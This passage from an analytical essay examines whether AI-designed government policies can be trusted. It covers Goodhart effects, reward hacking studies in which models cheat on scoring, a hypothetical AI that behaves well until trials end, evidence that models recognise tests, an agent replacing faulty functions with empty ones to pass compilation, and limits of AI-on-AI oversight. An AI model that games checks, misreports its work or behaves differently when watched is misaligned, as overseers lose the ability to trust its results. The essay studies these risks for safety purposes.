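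Rivalry also encourages adoption, though in government it looks milder than the fear of losing out that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. The officials in these cases mostly want to be first. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, and Rama promised Europe's first complete AI procurement model. Two technology officials in the Trump administration doubted Zerzan's claim, and one described such talk as "very much a marketing thing". Prestige is a real motive, but a government can gain much of it by announcing a plan before anything works, which may help explain why the plans go so far beyond the results. Google's scheduling rule fits the fear of losing out better, since a company that wastes more computing power than its rivals bears the extra expense every day.

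Blame for refusing a system that works is harder to document. An official who rejects one must explain the extra delay and expense, and "I don't understand how it reached this answer" is a weak defence against a list of good results. Some officials already express views that would add to this pressure. Justin Ubert, a technology manager at the DOT, told a conference panel that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The *Daily Maverick* columnist made the same argument from the public's side when asking about Diella's title.

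But adopters can also attract blame. In transport safety, people can more easily trace a crash to a faulty rule than identify who would have lived if a good rule had arrived sooner, so a cautious official may prefer the slow method. Lawsuits are another reason for caution. Former federal officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary. That could set an agency back years, more than the months it saved on drafting.

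The slow progress of the government cases fits these opposing pressures. When ProPublica asked about AI rulemaking at other agencies, four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no such plan. Albania had set a target for 2026, but the government had not yet built the system, and its economy minister said only that it aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, as the Media and Information Agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. All three governments still have people who can write a rule or judge a bid without AI, so they have at most reached reliance, not dependence.

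The public record could overstate or understate adoption. Governments advertise ambitious systems long before the systems operate, which makes adoption look faster than it is. But American agencies say little about their use of AI in individual rules, so some AI-made policy may already be in force without anyone outside the agency knowing.

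## Why early success is weak evidence

In most of the scenarios, people hand more decisions to AI because the earlier ones turned out well. That is reasonable, but a good result is evidence that a design is safe only if a harmful design would probably have done worse. Often a harmful design would have done just as well. People may have picked the design for its high score, and harmful designs can score highly too. The harm may be too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. Or the AI system that produced the design may behave well only while people are deciding whether to trust it.

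Simple arithmetic shows how much each possibility weakens the evidence. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 versions of a housing policy, a simulation scores them, and officials adopt the version with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true value plus the simulation's error. Value and error are unrelated, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and the same standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. That standard deviation is one unit.

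The highest score will be about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so scores spread √2 (about 1.41) times as widely as values. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. For the same reason, a score is on average half value and half error, so the officials should expect the top-scoring policy to be worth about 2.3.

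More generally, the expected share of value in a score is the variance of value divided by the variance of the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a version of this formula for very high scores that also covers cases where value and error are correlated. When value and error have equal variances, the share stays at one half, so a wider search finds better policies but also overstates their value more. The best of a million policies would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

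This is disappointing but hardly dangerous, since the winner has only about one chance in a thousand of being worse than an average policy. *The AI Economist* may offer a mild real example, since its tax schedule lost its lead over the Saez formula on the combined score when people replaced the simulated taxpayers. (The version with people was also simpler, so selection need not explain the whole difference.)

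The result is different if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose one of the 1,000 housing policies exploits a flaw in the simulation that adds 10 points to its score. That policy will almost always score highest. The flaw is unrelated to the policy's value, so the policy's expected value is zero. Officials see a score more than twice as high as before but get an average policy, or a worse one if the flaw adds points by concealing damage.

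Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how badly selection goes wrong depends on the distribution of the errors. With normal errors, the correlation between score and value among the top candidates fades extremely slowly as people become more selective. With power-law errors, which are very heavy-tailed, the correlation can turn negative if the errors have a heavier tail than the values. Choosing an even higher score then lowers the expected value.

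They also give a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If score and value have an overall correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, choosing more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and choosing the best of 1,000 is narrower still, since that is the top 0.1%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the problem is even worse if the poorest designs tend to have the largest errors in their scores. In their example, the expected value of the chosen design falls towards its minimum as its score rises. Policy could easily work like this, because the more harm a policy does, the more harm a faulty measure can miss.

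These results are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the ordinary disappointment that comes with an imperfect measure "regressional", and calls cases "extremal" when strong optimisation leads to conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal at all.

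This arithmetic depends most on whether scores for real policies have heavy-tailed errors, which the proofs do not settle. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in, as a recommender system changes its users' tastes. Most policies are meant to change their environment. A capable AI system also searches for designs that score well, rather than drawing them at random as the housing example assumes, so it is more likely to find a flaw if there is one.

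### Goals that the score leaves out

A perfectly accurate score can still mislead if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are scarce, the model limits the sum of the four numbers' squares to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

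Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1, below where it started. The measured score, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1. Anyone who evaluated the system when all four goals stood at 5 would find a real improvement, even if they counted all four.

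Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind. They assume that people always want more of every good, that resources are scarce, and that pushing any one good far enough costs so much of the others that the trade stops being worthwhile. The AI system pursues a fixed objective that omits at least one good, and it pushes that objective as far as possible. If an omitted good can also fall low enough, people eventually end up worse off than any level one cares to name, whatever method the system uses. (In the example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.)

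The theorem gives no timescale for "eventually", so the harm might take longer to appear than the policy lasts. Reviewers were also concerned about the theorem's relevance to practice, according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Its most important assumption is that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the objective with one built from the goods they currently care about most, as long as the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than they can react.

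That supports the hope that reformers could correct Christiano's proxies as they fail. But people in the model can see the full state of the world each time they update the objective, including the goods the objective omits. A government that watched only the official figures could not make such corrections, however often it reviewed its objective.

A design's safety record may also come from a weaker AI system than the one that later runs it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses systems that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. It finds that, under certain conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe even when the objective is bad, and catastrophe results from the system's competence. For example, an incompetent coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it would be very unlikely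 to bring down the grid. Years of safe operation by a modest system may therefore show only that it was too weak to do much damage.

Marklund and colleagues add that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. They also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces value.

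### AI systems that meet the measure and miss the purpose

Recent tests show that AI systems often get a high score without doing what their users wanted, which is known as reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes how models exploited faults in METR's scoring instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another set, and in every run of one particular task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function, or because those tasks were harder.

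The cheating did not come from misunderstanding the task. o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked it whether one such plan followed the user's intention. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

Reward hacking has persisted in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI checked five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear tendency for more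 capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

Reward hacking rates can be much higher when researchers plant shortcuts on purpose. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading AI agents worked on artificial data-analysis tasks with known loopholes, and 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. That percentage is weak evidence of how often loopholes occur in ordinary work, but it suggests that agents will frequently use one if it is there.

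Success on easy tasks can be a poor guide to hard ones. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models, and some that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models problems whose answers they could not obtain by cheating, and nearly all the models tried to cheat anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Governments would naturally try AI on simple rules first and, once it had done well, come to rely on it most for difficult rules, where its earlier record is the weakest evidence of how it will perform.

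Good results can also be accidental. In the simple text-based worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model appeared to respect a safety rule about interruption, but it had misunderstood its surroundings and might have stopped behaving well once it understood them.

Some evidence makes these findings less worrying. METR called the cheating it saw "relatively benign" because the models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Simple changes to the environment cut cheating in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks. The effect on scores can also be tiny. When Anthropic improved its check for unintended solutions on a web research test, it found three more, and the model's best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

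Almost all of this evidence comes from programming and similar technical work, where someone can usually check whether the answer was real. Policies can't be checked this way. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and METR expects similar behaviour even when a judge does the scoring, because systems could learn to be convincing instead of right. Nobody has shown this for AI-made laws, but a low rate of detected cheating in policy work would not show that cheating is rare, because it is much harder to detect there.

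### Harm that is rare or late

Even a measure that captures everything people care about can miss harm that seldom happens. Suppose a design has worked 300 times without a failure. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. People can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of uses without a failure, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of uses.

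Whether a 1% limit is reassuring depends on how much harm a failure would do. A data centre can rerun a failed job, but a safety rule that fails at one gas pipeline in a hundred would be a disaster. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 uses without a failure, and few public policies are ever used that many times.

The uses must also be independent. If a government tries a welfare rule in 300 towns, but the towns belong to ten regions and the towns in each region succeed or fail together, it has only ten independent cases. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 26%. If all ten regions share the same economic boom, the trial provides very little evidence about how the rule would work in a recession.

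Adding more cases to a trial does not reveal harm that begins after the trial ends. If a pension rule ruins funds in their twentieth year, 300 funds in their first year will show no failures, just as they would under a sound rule. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were neither toxic nor flammable. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

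AI could make late harm a bigger problem by improving early results. *What failure looks like* points out that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A system that learns this way will therefore tend to improve a policy's first-year figures more than its effects decades later, even if it has no incentive to trade one for the other.

### A designer that waits

The arithmetic so far doesn't depend on an AI system responding to the trial. A system with hidden aims could respond by behaving well until people trust it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are harmful, so each has a 10% chance of being harmful before any trial. If a trial would expose half of the harmful designs, the other 50 pass along with the 900 sound ones, and a design that passes has a 50 in 950 chance of being harmful, or 5.3%. If the trial would expose only 5% of the harmful designs, 95 of them pass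 and the chance is 9.5%. If the AI system that made the designs delays any harm until the trial is over, all 100 pass and the chance stays at 10%.

| Chance that a trial exposes a harmful design | Chance of harm after one clean trial | Independent clean trials needed to bring it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 4 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 47 |
| None, because the designer waits | 10% | No number is enough |

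A clean trial might even make the waiting designer slightly more likely. If accidents cause a tenth of the sound designs to fail, 810 of them pass along with all 100 harmful ones, and the chance of harm rises to 11%. A spotless record would then be marginally worse news than a merely good one. (The effect is small, and nobody should reject designs for working too well.)

These calculations do not apply equally to every design. A short program like Google's scheduling rule cannot change once people approve it, although it could contain an instruction that takes effect later. A system that continues to revise the rules, advise officials or run the service can change what it does at any time, so its record gives weaker assurance than the same record for a fixed design.

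The 10% starting figure matters too. Someone who thinks hidden aims are extremely unlikely will still be confident after a clean trial, and the arithmetic doesn't show that they are wrong. But if a system with hidden aims would have waited until after the trial to act on them, the clean result gave that person no further reason for confidence.

### Evidence that AI systems recognise tests

A system that waits would have to know when people are testing it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers published evidence that AI systems sometimes do. Researchers at Anthropic found signs in a model's internal activity that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude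 Opus 4.7 said in only about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation that it might be under test.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, while adding such reasoning reduced it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the result does not show that it had been hiding bad aims.

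The effects of recognising a test vary a great deal. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this recognition in that model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic suggests that the model may wonder whether it is being tested as part of spotting attempts at misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing stated suspicion of being tested has changed the answers of reasoning models that anyone can download only slightly at most.

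In *SayDo* (2026), which tests AI control of robots in simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Even so, *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then took the unsafe action anyway.

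Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot tell from an average score whether a system behaves differently in tests than in use. If the evaluator averages equally over both settings, a system that always behaves well in tests and never in use scores 50%, as does one that behaves well half the time in each. Averaging more runs will not distinguish the two systems. The evaluator has to compare the settings directly, which is difficult if the system can tell which one it is in.

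They also consider a hypothetical claim that a system is safe because a test finds covert misbehaviour in 5% of cases, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence indicates that being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, well over the limit.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. AISI researchers now examine whether models can tell a test from real use (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

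These studies show that some systems have part of the ability they would need to wait for a chance to gain power, and that some behave better when they suspect a test. The studies found no case of a system waiting in this way. Their results make the bottom row of the table worth considering, but don't show how often it applies.

### When a track record deserves trust

One objection is that most successful technologies earned trust through early success. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and passengers board aircraft without understanding them. People would have missed many benefits if they had refused everything whose early success might have been misleading. Human-made laws also have the same weaknesses. Politicians choose policies that voters like, and some of the harm appears only after those politicians leave office.

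The objection is right that a track record can be strong evidence. It is strongest when feedback comes quickly, there are many independent cases, and no designer with an interest in the result can influence it. Aspirin did well on all three. A headache goes away within hours or it doesn't, and millions of people have taken the drug in different circumstances. Its makers did have an interest in the result, which is why medicine relies on trials that manufacturers cannot simply grade themselves.

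Google's scheduling rule makes an enormous number of decisions, engineers can soon see whether computers are standing idle, and the rule is fixed code that they can read. Its first year of success was therefore good evidence that it would keep working under similar conditions. It was not evidence that an AI system could design a good pension law, because pensions fail in different ways and much more slowly.

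The comparison with human lawmakers is fair, but the AI searches far more options. A committee that chose the best of five random drafts from the earlier example would on average get a policy worth only about 0.8, while the AI search yields 2.3. With normal errors, the AI's policy is clearly better despite its exaggerated score. But if one of the thousand designs is flawed, the committee would come across it only once in 200 attempts, while the full search would choose it almost every time. Considering few options has therefore protected people from rare flaws in their measures.

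The planned uses of AI in government mostly lack the conditions that make a track record convincing. Transport accidents are rare, so it takes years to see whether a new rule has prevented any. Albania's tenders would provide better evidence, since there are many of them and losing bidders want to find mistakes, although an inflated contract can take a long time to be discovered. The Emirati system would track its own results, and faster lawmaking would make its record harder to use, because officials would choose the next laws before problems with the last ones had time to appear.

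## Checking designs that people cannot fully understand

When a track record provides little evidence about a design, people have to examine the design itself. The main reason to think they can is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm the answer is quick. If every design were this easy to check, people could leave the designing to AI systems, however capable those systems became, and keep control by checking the results.

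The multiplication is easy to check because everyone agrees what counts as a right answer and the test gives a conclusive result immediately, whoever supplied the numbers. Some AI-made designs are almost as easy to check, but others, including most important policies, are much harder.

### Chips and pensions

Electrical engineers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton have used AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. A human designer usually starts from a familiar template and adjusts it. The Princeton method, published in *Nature Communications* at the end of 2024, starts from the behaviour the engineer wants and searches for a metal pattern that would produce it. A neural network predicts what each pattern does to a signal. The layouts look almost random. Sengupta has said people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional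 ones.

An engineer can check such a layout without understanding it, by putting the chip on a laboratory bench, feeding in a signal and comparing the output with the specification. If the chip fails, only the chip is lost. But the test covers only the conditions the engineer tries. Someone who understands an ordinary layout can guess which conditions are likely to make it fail, such as heat, and test those. With a layout that nobody understands, engineers have to test more conditions to be equally confident.

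A pension reform is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs one under which people pay into a fund from the age of 25 and retire at 65. A full test would take forty years, and until then reviewers have to rely on forecasts that are sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. If the fund earns 5% a year, a pound saved at 25 grows to about £7.04 by retirement. At 4% it grows to £4.80, nearly a third less. Both rates are plausible guesses, so a reviewer could confirm all the arithmetic and still not know whether the reform will pay decent pensions.

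Reviewers could still look for contradictions with other laws and calculate how the fund would have fared in past recessions. These checks can expose a bad reform, but a reform that passes them isn't necessarily good. And no measurement can settle how much younger workers should pay to support older ones.

Christiano expects people to judge AI systems more and more by their results. This works well for chips, which give results within minutes, but each result from a pension reform would take forty years.

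### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematics seems ideal for checking, because a computer can verify a proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A person or an AI system translates the theorem and its definitions into Lean and then writes the proof. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from the definitions and axioms.

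Checking a proof gives an unusually strong guarantee because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. It also removes the problem of selection, because a proof that passes is valid however many failed attempts came before it.

Checking a solution can also be quicker than finding one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

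But Lean checks only the formal theorem, and people still have to confirm that it is the one they meant. A definition can differ subtly from the usual one. In Lean's standard library, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0 by convention, so a formula containing a fraction may not mean what it means in a textbook. A definition can even describe something that doesn't exist, in which case any claim about it is true but tells us nothing useful. Reading the definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the field.

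A Lean proof also can't show whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that one earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. One of the mathematicians behind the 2019 paper still called it creative.

OpenAI's largest release shows how quickly a model can produce more results than people can check this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

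About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results on old problems, and all ten came with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The share of results that were formally checked therefore fell from 100% to about 42%, even though the number checked rose from ten to about 156.

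Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Mint credits researchers with spotting errors soon after the release. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since nobody could have read most of them in a day.

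Independent checking had barely begun in the days after the release. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians, about how to publish the work, but the panel had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Association for Human Mathematics, which urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objected to companies releasing masses of machine-written text before people start checking it.

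Experts also need clear writing to check a result. *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (24tv.ua, 2026) retells the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. The author and the checker were both OpenAI models, and without an expert review she could not tell which was wrong.

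Experts can also misjudge informal proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After feedback from specialists, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

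Proofs of this kind could cover some parts of a policy. Software could prove that under a given tax schedule nobody's take-home pay falls when they earn more. It could not prove that the schedule is fair or that people will keep working, because those claims depend on people's values and behavior as well as the formula. A government that advertised a "verified" tax law might have verified only the claims about its formula, which are easier to check.

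### More designs than people can read

Even if people could check any single design, AI may produce designs faster than people can check them. The best evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product.

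The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

If a reviewer has the same hours but 2.09 times as many changes to read, the time available for each change falls to 48% of what it was. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would fall to about 27%. The number of reviewers grew by half, but the company's total volume of changes tripled, so the load on each reviewer still doubled.

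The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of changes with at least one comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

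Percentages alone don't show how much the total number of changes grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. People were therefore carefully reviewing more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total.

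Quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of all changes. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but He and colleagues regard it as weak evidence because a high merge rate means less once reviewers become more lenient. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

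These figures make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about slow or hidden damage. People revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than patching it. A rare security flaw might go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never prompt a revert. People who read less of the code may also notice fewer of its faults. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all changes per developer rose 1.8 times, but this difference is harder to interpret because the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

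This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains and less strain on reviewers. The exact size of AI's effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

A more extreme case suggests that volume alone need not defeat checking. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and it consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator describes how AI translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Jarred Sumner, who used one of its models for much of the work.)

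The new version added over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner instead relied on AI reviewers and on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks on what the program does. He merged the new version once every test had passed on all six platforms.

He also confirmed that the tests were running. This was sensible because at one point Claude had treated an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty ones. The new version reached users in June, and Sumner says that the program started slightly faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence on his own computer that Anthropic's coding tool was using an unreleased version of Bun.

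The translation was easy to check because the new program was meant to do exactly what the old one did. A new welfare law has no older version that it should match exactly. The test suite also had gaps. Bun's team had been running it on every change to the old version, which still contained many of the memory errors that prompted the rewrite. Rust prevents many such errors, but the tests cannot show that the new version is free of other faults they were not written to find.

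### Using AI to check AI

If people can't read everything, they can have other AI systems read it. Sumner had one copy of Claude write each piece of code and at least two more review it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught several bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

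Those reviewers were about as capable as the author. Checking becomes harder when a system can produce designs that its overseer couldn't have made. Research on "scalable oversight" addresses this problem. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. One might argue that a pension reform is affordable, and the other might reply that this depends entirely on a 5% return. The judge then has to assess only that assumption, not the whole reform.

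Debate works if exposing a flaw is easier than hiding it. It fails if the judge cannot understand the flaw even after the opponent points it out, or if both debaters overlook it. A judge may also reward the better speaker.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures how the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Both players have Elo ratings, as in chess. If the stronger player leads by d points, the weaker one wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so a 400-point lead leaves the weaker player about a 9% chance. A player's rating in each game rises with general ability only within a certain range, because a player below that range cannot do the task and extra ability above it adds nothing. Engels fits this relationship between ability and rating to four games, including debate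 and a game about code with hidden back doors.

The same study examines a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but more steps create more chances to fail. As an invented example, suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage at every step. In a single step, the overseer would still be 400 points behind. Splitting the gap into two equal steps would make each check an even match, but both checks would have to succeed.

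| Steps in the chain | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Even with four steps, the best number here, the chain fails two times in three. Giving the overseer a bigger advantage would help considerably, so the rules of the check may matter as much as the checker's ability. The calculation assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If a bad system passes and then has to check its successor, the later checks may be worse than useless.

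The assumption of independence matters just as much when several systems check the same design. If two AI checkers each miss 10% of harmful designs and their mistakes are independent, only one of the 100 harmful designs in the earlier example would get past both. But if the second checker misses 60% of the designs that the first missed, six would get past both.

More checkers would help less than people might expect. If each new checker misses 60% of what all the others missed, it takes six new checkers to get the miss rate below 1%. Even that is optimistic, because the designs that remain are probably the hardest to judge. AI systems could also easily make mistakes on the same cases, known as correlated errors, because they learn from similar data by similar methods.

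Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choices. One pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had never announced any connection.

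This 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the example above is how often the second checker errs when the first has erred. Both rates matter to a reviewer, because a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the original will approve a mistake only if it has made the same one.

More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So a second opinion from another accurate model may add less than that model's accuracy suggests.

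Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also tended to underrate more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weaker overseer could reject a stronger system's best designs for the same reason.

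These results come from exam questions and job applications, not laws, and from models that are now old, so they don't show how often today's systems would miss the same flaw in a policy. But they do make it unsafe to assume that two AI approvals are independent just because the models came from different companies. A different kind of check, such as a bench measurement or a test suite, is more likely to catch an error that AI reviewers share. Sumner's reviewers and coder were all Claude, so the tests were especially valuable in his process.

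### When the designer argues for the design

An AI system that designs a policy may also write the case for it and answer officials' questions. If the system is very persuasive, a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

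AI still did better, raising agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who raised it by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In a fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in extra donations for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

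AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

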